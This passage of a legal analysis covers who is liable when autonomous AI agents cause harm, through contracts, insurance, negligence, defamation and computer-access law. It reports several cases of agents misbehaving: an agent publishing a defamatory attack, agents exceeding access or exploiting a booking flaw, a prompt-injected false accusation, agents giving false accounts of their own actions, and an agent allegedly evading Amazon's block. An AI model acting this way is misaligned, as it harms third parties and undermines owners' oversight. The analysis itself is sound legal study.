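- An agent can edit its own personality file.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe the Shambaugh case as a reversal of the usual situation, in which people know who runs a system and can see that it is artificial. Here the agent had a human-like identity and was at first the only visible actor. The researchers trace this identity to OpenClaw's default template, which includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." This explanation understates the role of the operator, who had set up the agent's accounts.

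The score of 17 out of 20 is based on three public sources: OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis. It therefore adds no independent evidence about what happened to Shambaugh, and it does not measure how often accountability fails. Some of the answers are also debatable. Nguyen and colleagues did not detect commercial pressure, because OpenClaw is open source, yet they name OpenAI as a sponsor. They note that a condition they did not detect may still exist.

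Legal liability also requires less than their idea of accountability does, because a court doesn't have to find out why a model produced a sentence to hold a person liable for letting the model publish it. One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared this to a dog bite, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog. In the Shambaugh case, nobody appears to have asked a court to order GitHub or the model providers to help identify the operator, so it is unclear whether tracing the operator was impossible.

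The researchers accept that the law can make people pay regardless of fault, or restrict where agents may operate, so a defendant who cited the paper to support an autonomy defence would be misreading it.

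## What the contracts say and whom they bind

The tradesman in Harm A has no contract with anyone in the chain, but the agent's owner has several: the forum's terms of service, the model provider's terms of use, and OpenClaw's licence. The companies and volunteers behind the technology wrote these documents, which leave most of the risk with the owner.

### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

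Moltbook started with five short rules. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that these rules described agents as responsible for the content they posted, and that humans were expected to monitor and manage their agents. The rules were useless for dividing legal responsibility because nobody can sue an agent, but owners could argue in a dispute with the forum that they had agreed only to supervise.

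Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). New terms followed within a week, and Business Insider reported on them on 16 March, according to the news site Digital Today. Under these terms, agents have no "legal eligibility" to use the service, and each user agrees to be "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". This applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, a summary of coverage by The Verge.

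An owner who has accepted the words about autonomy can hardly use the autonomy defence against Meta by claiming that the agent acted alone. Meta made no promise to the tradesman, but he could still show the clause to a court as evidence that the owner knew an agent might act without instructions.

The clause binds an owner only if the owner accepted the terms. In January, an agent could register itself after reading the forum's skill. After the purchase, Meta cancelled every agent's key and required owners to accept the new terms and pass a human verification check to get a new one. This gives Meta a much better record of consent. But an owner who abandoned an agent before March may never have agreed to the clause, even if the agent's old posts are still online.

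The new terms also say that Moltbook doesn't guarantee that what agents post is true, and that users agree not to rely on it in place of their own judgment. This could help the forum against a user who acted on a false post. It helps much less against the tradesman, who is complaining that his customers believed the accusation.

Shapiro concludes that the terms make the human operator "legally and practically accountable" for what an agent does. That is true between the operator and Meta, but it overstates the terms' effect on everyone else, because Meta can't decide by contract whom the tradesman may sue.

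### Model providers and OpenClaw's licence

Model providers also limit what they will pay their own users. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individuals capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the user's payments for the service over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms that year set the cap at the greater of $100 or six months' payments, and they made users responsible for actions the model took in response to their requests. Google's general terms set it at the greater of $200 or 12 months' payments. Companies revise these terms often, so a court would need to find the version that applied when the harm happened.

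The sums are small. An owner who pays $20 a month has paid $240 in a year, which is 0.6% of the tradesman's $40,000.

Many OpenClaw owners come under a different set of terms because they connect the harness to a model with an API key, a code that lets a program use the model directly. Usage is usually billed by the amount of text. Providers generally write the terms for these keys for businesses, though the customer may be a hobbyist. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 limited its liability to the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. They also contained indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Anthropic promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the model's output infringed a copyright. That promise does not help an owner facing a defamation claim or a demand to restore deleted files.

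The customer also agreed to indemnify the provider against some outsiders' claims about material the customer submitted or about forbidden uses. In Harm A, if the tradesman sued the provider and won, the provider might ask the owner to reimburse it, arguing that the owner's agent had submitted the planted accusation to the model.

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a short licence common among free programs. Users receive the software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", and the authors and copyright holders disclaim liability for any claim or damages connected with it. This is reasonable because a volunteer who gives a program away earns no money from it to cover the risk, and few people would publish free code if every user could sue them over a bug.

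The licence is poor evidence that the owner received a proper warning, because the same words come with free calculators and fonts and don't describe the danger of giving a language model free access to a computer. OpenClaw's security documentation is far more specific and would matter more to both sides. A company that sells a hosted version of OpenClaw would also need its own disclaimer, since the licence protects the authors and copyright holders and doesn't automatically extend to a reseller.

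### Why the terms settle little for a victim

Suppose the tradesman sues the forum and wins, and suppose the forum's terms include an indemnity from the agent's owner. The money would then move as follows:

1. The tradesman never accepted the terms, so the forum can't use them to reduce what it owes him. It pays him $40,000.
2. The forum asks the owner to reimburse it.
3. The owner has only $5,000. The forum takes that and absorbs the other $35,000.
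4. The owner asks the model provider to share the loss and runs into the $240 cap.

The tradesman has his money after the first step, and the later steps don't affect him. If he had sued only the owner, he would have collected $5,000, and the clause making the owner "solely responsible" would not have increased that amount. An indemnity is worth no more than the assets of whoever gave it, which is a serious weakness when the operator is a private individual.

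Whether "solely responsible" amounts to an indemnity is also debatable, because the phrase assigns responsibility but contains no express promise to repay anyone. Unless the terms contained that promise elsewhere, Meta would have to persuade a court to read one into them.

The tradesman probably could not enforce the clause himself as a promise by the owner to pay for the agent's conduct. In England and the United States, an outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the people who made it meant to give the outsider that right, and online terms often expressly rule this out.

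Harm B differs because the stranger whose archive disappeared also uses the cloud-storage service, and so probably has a contract with it. That contract may exclude claims for lost data, cap them at a small sum or send them to private arbitration. The stranger's claim against the host could therefore fail because of terms the stranger accepted, but the claim against the agent's owner would be unaffected. The same would be true of the tradesman if he had an account on the forum.

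Contracts matter even more to a business that uses an agent itself. For example, the liability caps in PocketOS's contracts with its suppliers could directly limit how much it recovers from them for its deleted data.

Customers can also bring a claim against a business before it has settled any dispute with the supplier of its AI agent. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Cripps explains that this applies even when another company supplied, trained or hosted the system, and it advises businesses to obtain contractual protection from that company.

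### When courts refuse to enforce a term

Courts can refuse to enforce some of these terms against a company's own users. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. A business also can't use a consumer contract to exclude its liability for negligently causing death or injury. European Union law has a very similar test for unfair terms.

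American courts more often ask whether a term is unconscionable. They consider how the company obtained agreement, for example whether it hid the term or offered no real choice, and how one-sided the term is. California courts also generally refuse to enforce an advance release of liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. But American courts enforce many ordinary liability caps in online terms, and an owner who had paid little or nothing for a service would have difficulty getting one struck out.

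Moltbook's clause would probably be enforceable in some situations and not in others. Making owners answer for agents they configured and sent to the site isn't obviously unfair. The clause would be much harder to defend if somebody had broken into the forum and posted with the owner's key, as Wiz showed was possible in January 2026, because the forum could have prevented the post and the owner could not.

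Regulators can also press a company to change its terms before anyone sues. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. In *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published that day, the Competition and Markets Authority wrote that terms "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". The regulator, which has the power to fine Meta, had spent several weeks in discussions with the company, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The statement doesn't identify the changes, and Muse is a separate product from Moltbook, so this is not a ruling on the "solely responsible" clause.

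Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the regulator had used that power since April to impose fines of more than £11.8 million and order over £2.3 million in redress. It had also published updated guidance on unfair terms.

A hobbyist with an API key may be able to rely on consumer law even if the provider's terms describe its customers as businesses. In the UK, a person counts as a consumer if they were acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, and the business has to prove that they weren't. Someone who runs an agent to sort family photographs would normally qualify, but someone who uses one to find paying clients might not.

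All of this protects the owner. If a court struck out the provider's cap, the owner could ask the provider for a larger share of the $40,000, but the tradesman would benefit only if the owner could not otherwise pay him. Two other measures concern makers more directly. EU product liability law bars manufacturers from using contract clauses to exclude their liability to injured people, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would limit such clauses.

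### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about risks, so Anthropic has described its own legal exposure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its offering document to the US securities regulator, and it filed the document publicly on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One warning is that more autonomous AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

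The document also discusses who might sue. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on a copy seen in September, reports that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and that Anthropic considers the legal framework uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the uncertainty extends to the protections in its contracts. Anthropic wrote many of those contracts, yet it evidently does not count on their terms to defeat every claim, even from people who accepted them. The terms are weaker still against the tradesman, who is neither a customer nor a user.

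However, lawyers list remote risks alongside likely ones, because investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company left out, and an extra warning has almost no downside. The filing therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects to lose such cases, or how many it expects. It would help the tradesman most in arguing that the harm was foreseeable. If Anthropic were his provider, it could not easily argue that nobody expected an agent to do harm unsupervised, at least for events after the filing.

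*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. The prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit, presumably ones that Anthropic has given to others. Insurance did not fully cover an earlier loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

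A single model can run inside many agents at once, so one flaw could cause the same harm in many places. Nothing above suggests that a large provider would struggle to pay one tradesman, but ten thousand claims the size of Harm A would come to $400 million.

### Insurance for agents

The owner's liability insurance policy may be the most useful contract for the victim, because the insurer can afford to pay. The insurer normally pays only if the owner is legally responsible and the policy covers that kind of harm. In the United States, it usually pays for the owner's lawyer as well.

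The actuary James Li works through three invented business cases in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (2026). In the first, an agent leaks its login details to an outside service, which falls under cyber insurance. In the second, an agent working for a claims adjuster sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, which falls under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. In the third, two agents on Moltbook discuss a shared task and one reveals details of its owner's clients, which could involve both types of insurance.

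James Li considers it settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner, and thinks the open question is how to price the risk. He is too confident about the first point, because even if the law treats an agent as its owner's tool, a court may still have to decide whether the owner was careless and whether anyone else should contribute to the damages.

His argument about pricing is stronger. Insurers base premiums on past claims, and agents have hardly any claims history. He adds that the record of what an agent did is often sparse and that its behaviour can vary from one run to the next. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues supports his point that agents are unpredictable.

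Some insurers now exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the basic policy that many businesses hold. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an even broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A business that runs an agent therefore needs to check its policy at each renewal, because the new policy may exclude harm that the old one covered.

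Other companies now sell the missing cover. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, launched a policy that covers businesses when their AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company started the same year and links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard. These products suit firms that can document and test their systems, but are a poor fit for someone running OpenClaw at home with the default settings.

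That person would have to seek cover under their household policy. Standard American homeowner's insurance covers liability only for bodily injury and accidental damage to physical property. The work the tradesman lost because of a false statement is neither, so the basic policy would not cover Harm A.

Many insurers sell a "personal injury" extension that includes cover for libel and slander. Umbrella policies, which provide additional liability cover, often include it too. An owner with this extension would have a good chance of cover for the $40,000. Standard wording excludes statements the policyholder knew to be false, but the owner in Harm A was asleep and had never seen the accusation. The insurer could still refuse to pay if the agent was working for the owner's business or if the policy had an added AI exclusion.

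If the tradesman proves that the owner deliberately spread a lie, he may win the case but lose access to the insurance money, so a claim based on carelessness could be worth more to him, even if he suspects malice. The owner also has a reason to keep the interaction log, because policies generally require the holder to cooperate with the insurer's investigation. Deleting the machine, as Rathbun's operator did, could put the cover at risk.

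The household policy probably would not cover Harm B, even with the extension. American courts have often held that electronic data is not physical property, so the $3,000 cost of restoring the archive would not count as property damage. The stranger would have had a much better chance of being paid if the agent had destroyed the original letters.

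## Law and rulings on the operator

Courts have ruled mostly on companies that use or sell AI, and rarely on private people whose agents cause harm. Older rules still apply to private owners. Contract law can bind an owner to a deal the agent made, negligence law covers carelessness in running the agent, and defamation law covers what the agent publishes.

### Promises an agent makes

American agency law sets out when one person's acts have legal consequences for another. It covers an estate agent or a lawyer who commits a client to a deal, but it does not count an AI program as an agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow, requires both the agent and the principal (whoever the agent acts for) to be persons, and its definition of a person in section 1.04 leaves out computer programs. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that the law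 treats a program as an instrument of its user, comparable to a typewriter or a fax machine.

The law treats a program as an instrument and not as a legal person, which is usually bad for its owner. An employer can escape vicarious liability if a worker causes harm on a "frolic", a detour for the worker's own purposes. DeMott argues that a program's malfunction is not comparable to such a detour, and that the user bears the same consequences as for any other faulty instrument, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. She was writing around 2006 about programs that made deals within fixed limits, whereas a language model can take steps that nobody listed in advance. But the rule should still hold, because it depends on who counts as a legal person and not on how capable the software is.

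The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, leads to a similar result for contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used to start or answer electronic dealings without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one. The intention that a contract needs comes from the owner's decision to set up and use the program.

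Section 14 defeats only the objection that nobody meant to agree at the time. The other side must still prove that the message came from the owner. A login is good evidence of this, but not conclusive. They must also show that the exchange was an agreement under ordinary contract law.

If American law applied to the agent that promised a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, the organiser could produce the emails from the owner's account, and the owner could not avoid liability by saying they had never read the emails. The owner would have a better argument that the organiser had no good reason to think the owner wanted the deal.

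The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to approach such disputes with the ideas they use for human agents. An owner gives an agent actual authority through instructions, settings or a habit of letting it handle such tasks. An agent has apparent authority when the owner's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent may act. An owner who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps its benefits ratifies it, which has the same effect as approving it beforehand. Under this approach, someone who asked an agent only to sort their email gave it no actual authority to sponsor anything.

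Apparent authority is less clear. DeMott describes a case in which a man used an email address at another company's domain to order scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757 bounced. The court refused to hold that company liable, because the address alone did not show that he could commit it to such a purchase. The Davos owner is in a weaker position than the company was, because the agent wrote from its owner's account and, unless it disclosed that it was software, its messages would have looked like the owner's own.

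When an agent does something its owner never had in mind, the outcome can depend on how the court treats the agent. The owner may have to honour the deal if the agent is merely an instrument, but may not have to if the organiser must prove that the agent had authority. The Restatement and the statute support the instrument view, though few courts have had to choose between the two approaches.

### Getting out of a mistaken deal

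Section 10 of the Act, on mistakes, mainly helps people who deal with somebody else's agent. Suppose a customer types 1,000 tickets instead of 10, and the seller's agent offers no chance to correct the order. The customer can cancel if they promptly report the error, return what they received and have not benefited from it. The seller can't remove this protection by contract.

If the agent itself makes the error, its owner usually has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is stricter. American courts can release a party who alone was mistaken if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and that party had not accepted the risk of it. They also require that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An owner who let an agent negotiate without a confirmation step arguably accepted the risk. The owner's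 chances are much better if the price was absurd or if the other side used prompt injection to get the agreement.

It is also unclear whose mistake counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, partly because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. English courts may follow Singapore's decisions but do not have to. A language model often gives different answers to the same request, so an English judge might reasonably look at what the owner knew while the agent was running.

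German courts treat an automated message as a declaration by the person who uses the system. That person may be able to cancel the declaration for certain kinds of mistake, but must then generally compensate the other side for relying on it. In the Davos case, this could mean paying the organiser for the loss of a real sponsor it had turned away, up to the value of the original deal.

### Lending a login carelessly

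The stranger in Harm B has no contract to rely on and would have to prove negligence. People whose actions create a risk generally owe a duty of care to those they might foreseeably injure. An owner who gives an agent the login to a shared folder puts other people's files at risk.

The owner might reply that deleted scans are only a financial loss, for which courts are less willing to impose a duty. Some American courts have extended property claims to electronic records, which would help the stranger argue that a digital archive should be protected like a box of letters.

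The next issue is breach, or whether the owner took too little care. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how a business chose its supplier, tested the agent, monitored it, kept people involved and responded to incidents. For a home user, a court would probably look at simpler things, such as which folders the agent could reach and whether it needed approval to delete files. The law generally expects a beginner to be as careful as anyone else doing the same thing.

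American judges sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is its burden, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose one request in 500 to free up space leads an agent to delete somebody's $3,000 archive, an expected loss of $6 per request. Reading a confirmation prompt might take the owner a minute, worth perhaps 50 cents, so leaving the prompt off would be careless. If only one request in 100,000 led to a deletion, the expected loss would be 3 cents, and leaving the prompt off would not be careless under the formula.

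Nobody knows the real probability of harm, and the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues did not measure it. A court would therefore probably give more weight to the warnings in OpenClaw's documentation and to how easily the owner could have turned approvals on.

The vague request also counts against the owner. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that law and computer science have both long dealt with incomplete instructions, but computer scientists have paid too little attention to outsiders who deal with an agent. A human helper who found a stranger's family letters in a shared folder would probably ask before deleting them. An owner who can't count on an agent to ask has more reason to specify what it must not touch.

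The stranger can at least bring the case cheaply. A $3,000 claim is within the small-claims limit in most American states and in England, so the stranger may not need a lawyer.

### When the agent does something unusual

The owner in Harm B could argue that they asked for more space and never imagined that the agent would delete somebody else's archive. When courts decide causation, whether this kind of harm was foreseeable generally matters more than the exact sequence of events. Deleting the wrong files is an obvious risk of a clean-up. The owner would have a much better argument if the agent had emailed an insult to the stranger's employer.

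The agent is not a person, so its deletion of the archive shouldn't count as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. But the owner was not necessarily careless. Someone who uses a hammer that looks sound isn't negligent if a hidden flaw sends the head through a neighbour's window. An owner may fail with the defence that the agent acted autonomously, which California now bars by statute, and still win by showing that they could not reasonably have expected the harm.

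This argument weakens once the owner has seen the agent misbehave. Andrew Bird's first request, to book a fitness class, gave him little reason to expect that the agent would exploit a flaw in the gym's system. After it had done so, asking about moving up the waitlist was riskier. The operator of the Rathbun agent is in a worse position for the six days that the agent kept running after the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

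The owner may still be liable in Harm A even though another person planted the post deliberately. If a house-sitter leaves the front door open and a thief walks in, the theft is the very risk that made leaving it open careless. Prompt injection is a similar risk for an agent that reads strangers' posts and can publish without approval. Defamation is still the tradesman's better claim.

Negligence law also leaves a gap when the owner takes reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if such care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Suppose the owner in Harm B had given precise instructions, limited the agent's access and turned on approvals, and the agent had got around all three. The stranger would probably have no negligence claim against the owner and would bear the $3,000 loss. Some scholars would close the gap by treating agents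 like employees.

France may already have a stricter rule. Its Civil Code makes people responsible, without proof of fault, for damage done by things in their custody. It is debatable whether this covers software and whether a home user has custody of a model on a provider's servers. French negligence law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. German negligence law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, so the stranger would have to show that losing the scans damaged one of them. This is harder because the storage company owned the physical disks.

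### The Air Canada and Workday cases

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but staff later said the airline didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

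In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers called it remarkable that the airline in effect presented its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but Rivers's reasoning is persuasive and applies equally to a hobbyist who runs an agent. Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

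The rest of the decision is less useful against a private owner. An airline invites its customers to rely on its website, and Moffatt did. In Harm A, the tradesman's customers relied on the false post, but he did not, and the agent's owner had no business relationship with him or with them.

A larger case involves Workday, a company that sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley sued it for discrimination based on race, age and disability after he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and got none of them. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants across the country to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against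 anyone, and Frankfurt Kurnit's account from June 2026 mentions no final judgment.

The 2024 ruling in Mobley's case treated Workday itself, a company and therefore a legal person, as the employer's agent. The actuary James Li misleadingly describes the ruling as giving that role to the AI system. The case is compatible with the rule that software is an instrument. It depends on anti-discrimination statutes that cover employers of a certain size and their agents, so it has almost no bearing on somebody running OpenClaw at home. Its main relevance here is that a supplier can share liability with the business that uses its product.

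### Defamation when nobody wrote the words

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware Superior Court ruling, lists the elements of defamation in that state. The victim must show a defamatory statement, its publication to somebody else, a reference to the victim, a reader who understood the defamatory meaning, and injury. Harm A easily meets most of these requirements. The post named the tradesman and accused him of something close to theft, and customers who believed it cancelled $40,000 of work. The owner could not excuse the post as a repetition of somebody else's accusation, because the law generally treats repeating a defamatory claim as making it.

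Fault is the harder element. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation over a matter of public concern must prove at least negligence about whether the statement was true, and many states require this in other cases too. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

If an employee writes a lie, agency law can attribute the employee's knowledge to the employer. A program is only an instrument, so it has no knowledge to attribute to its owner, even if its log contains entries about checking or doubting a claim. A court would have to look at what the owner knew and did. In Harm A, the owner was asleep and had never seen the accusation, so a politician in the tradesman's place would have great difficulty proving actual malice. The tradesman, as a private person, could argue that the owner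 was careless to let an agent read strangers' posts and publish accusations without review.

The best-known American ruling on AI and defamation is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a Georgia trial court in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that Judge Tracie Cason gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour:

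1. A reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew within 90 minutes that the story was false.
2. Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert on its efforts to reduce errors.
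3. He had no damages to recover, and admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

The tradesman's case is stronger on the first and third points. His customers saw an ordinary public statement and acted on it, and he can calculate his loss. The forum's general warning that agents' posts may be false would help the owner somewhat, but only if readers saw it and took it seriously.

The second point could help either side. The judge refused to find a publisher negligent merely because it knew that mistakes were possible, since that would amount to strict liability. An agent's owner could rely on this reasoning, but OpenAI had evidence of substantial precautions, while the owner in Harm A had kept the default settings. The tradesman could also fill the gap in Walters's evidence by pointing to OpenClaw's approval controls.

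In *Starbuck*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He had complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first statement he sued over came on 14 August. Such warnings can be evidence that a defendant knew of a problem before publishing again.

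Google argued, among other things, that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements or that Google had acted with actual malice. In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss any part of the case. On publication, she cited his allegations that two people had approached him about false statements and that output from Google's AI said it had given such statements to 2,843,917 users.

The plaintiff faced a low hurdle on the motion to dismiss, because Delaware requires only that success be reasonably conceivable, and Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss but later lost his case.

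Starbuck also alleges that the chatbot admitted to a deliberate bias against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams would not rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that an AI could understand its own programming. A court should be cautious about such admissions at trial, because agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues gave false accounts of their own actions.

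There are still few cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth American claims over AI output in June. Sergii Grybniak brought both, against Google and X, over output stating that a court had held him responsible for fraud or deception. The court had found only that he failed to register a securities offering, and he settled the fraud allegations without admitting them. He says the false output continued after he complained.

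In all of these cases, the defendant was a company behind the AI, not a private person running an agent. A case involving a University of Tennessee coach may be closer to the operator's situation. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) describes it as a test of AI-generated content.

Once the tradesman writes to complain, the owner can no longer plead ignorance if they leave the accusation online. American law sometimes imposes liability for deliberately failing to remove a defamatory statement from property under one's control. Courts have not applied this rule consistently online, and they usually judge actual malice at the time of publication. The owner should still delete the post at once to limit the loss and remove this argument. American intermediary immunity can also protect individual users who pass on other people's words. The owner would try to use it, although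 here the agent wrote its own version.

Shambaugh would have a harder case than the tradesman on some points. Courts often treat accusations of insecurity or prejudice as opinions, which are not defamatory under American law unless they imply false facts. He would do better to rely on the details he says the agent invented and presented as fact.

### Defamation in England and Germany

Under English law, the victim must show serious harm to reputation but doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, doubts that a claim like Walters's would meet the serious harm test, because the one person who saw the statement didn't believe it. The tradesman's cancelled jobs would be good evidence of serious harm.

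Tedone considers it unresolved who, if anyone, publishes an AI-generated statement. English judges have looked for some awareness of the words or a general responsibility for publishing them. An owner who connected an agent to a public forum under their own account has arguably taken on that responsibility, even if they were asleep when it posted.

The owner might have a defence under the Defamation Act 1996, which protects people who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act's definition of an author excludes somebody who never intended to publish their statement at all, so a hobbyist could argue that the defence applies. But the owner would have to prove that they took care, which would be difficult with the default settings. The defence would also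 no longer apply once the tradesman's letter arrived.

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was challenging the ruling. The ruling concerns a company that runs its own AI on its own site, so it is only a loose comparison for a hobbyist whose agent acts on someone else's platform.

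The German Civil Code is more directly useful to the tradesman. It allows damages against anyone who spreads a false factual claim that endangers another person's livelihood, if they should have known it was false. The tradesman would have to show that the owner was careless to get damages, but generally not to get an order removing the post.

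## Rulings on agents that log in as their owner

A platform host that bans agents may also want to sue when one signs in with a customer's password, even if the customer asked it to and nobody lost anything. American hosts have mostly relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. But the Act has no express rule on whose permission counts when the customer holds the password and the host owns the computers.

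### What "without authorization" means

The Act is mainly a criminal statute, but people who suffer losses from a violation can also sue. A host usually has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access they had, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Act doesn't define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide what it means.

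*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned Power's website, which gathered people's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' permission, sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter demanding that Power stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power got around the block. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable for continuing after the letter, even though its users had given permission. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, whom the bank can still turn away. The court added that breaking a site's terms of use is not enough by itself to establish liability. The trial court later awarded Facebook about $80,000.

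In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose was improper. It held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too.

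In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the data company hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that could be viewed without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that prevented LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, because the Act probably does not cover pages that anyone can read without a password. That ruling was not final, and hiQ eventually lost on other grounds. The trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

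An agent that only reads public pages therefore carries little risk under the Act. The risk is greater when it signs in, especially if the host has told the agent's owner or developer to stop. English law is simpler about whose permission counts. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is the permission of a person entitled to control access to the program or data. But the 1990 Act creates only criminal offences, so a host would need another legal basis to claim money.

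### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on AI agents concerns Comet, a web browser that the startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon while signed in as the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back its next instructions.

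Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Agents usually identify themselves through the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to a website. The Assistant did not identify itself in this label, so Amazon could not easily tell it from a human customer.

Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the label to avoid the block. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification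 and putting customers' data at risk. Amazon sued in November under the federal Act and a similar California statute from 1987.

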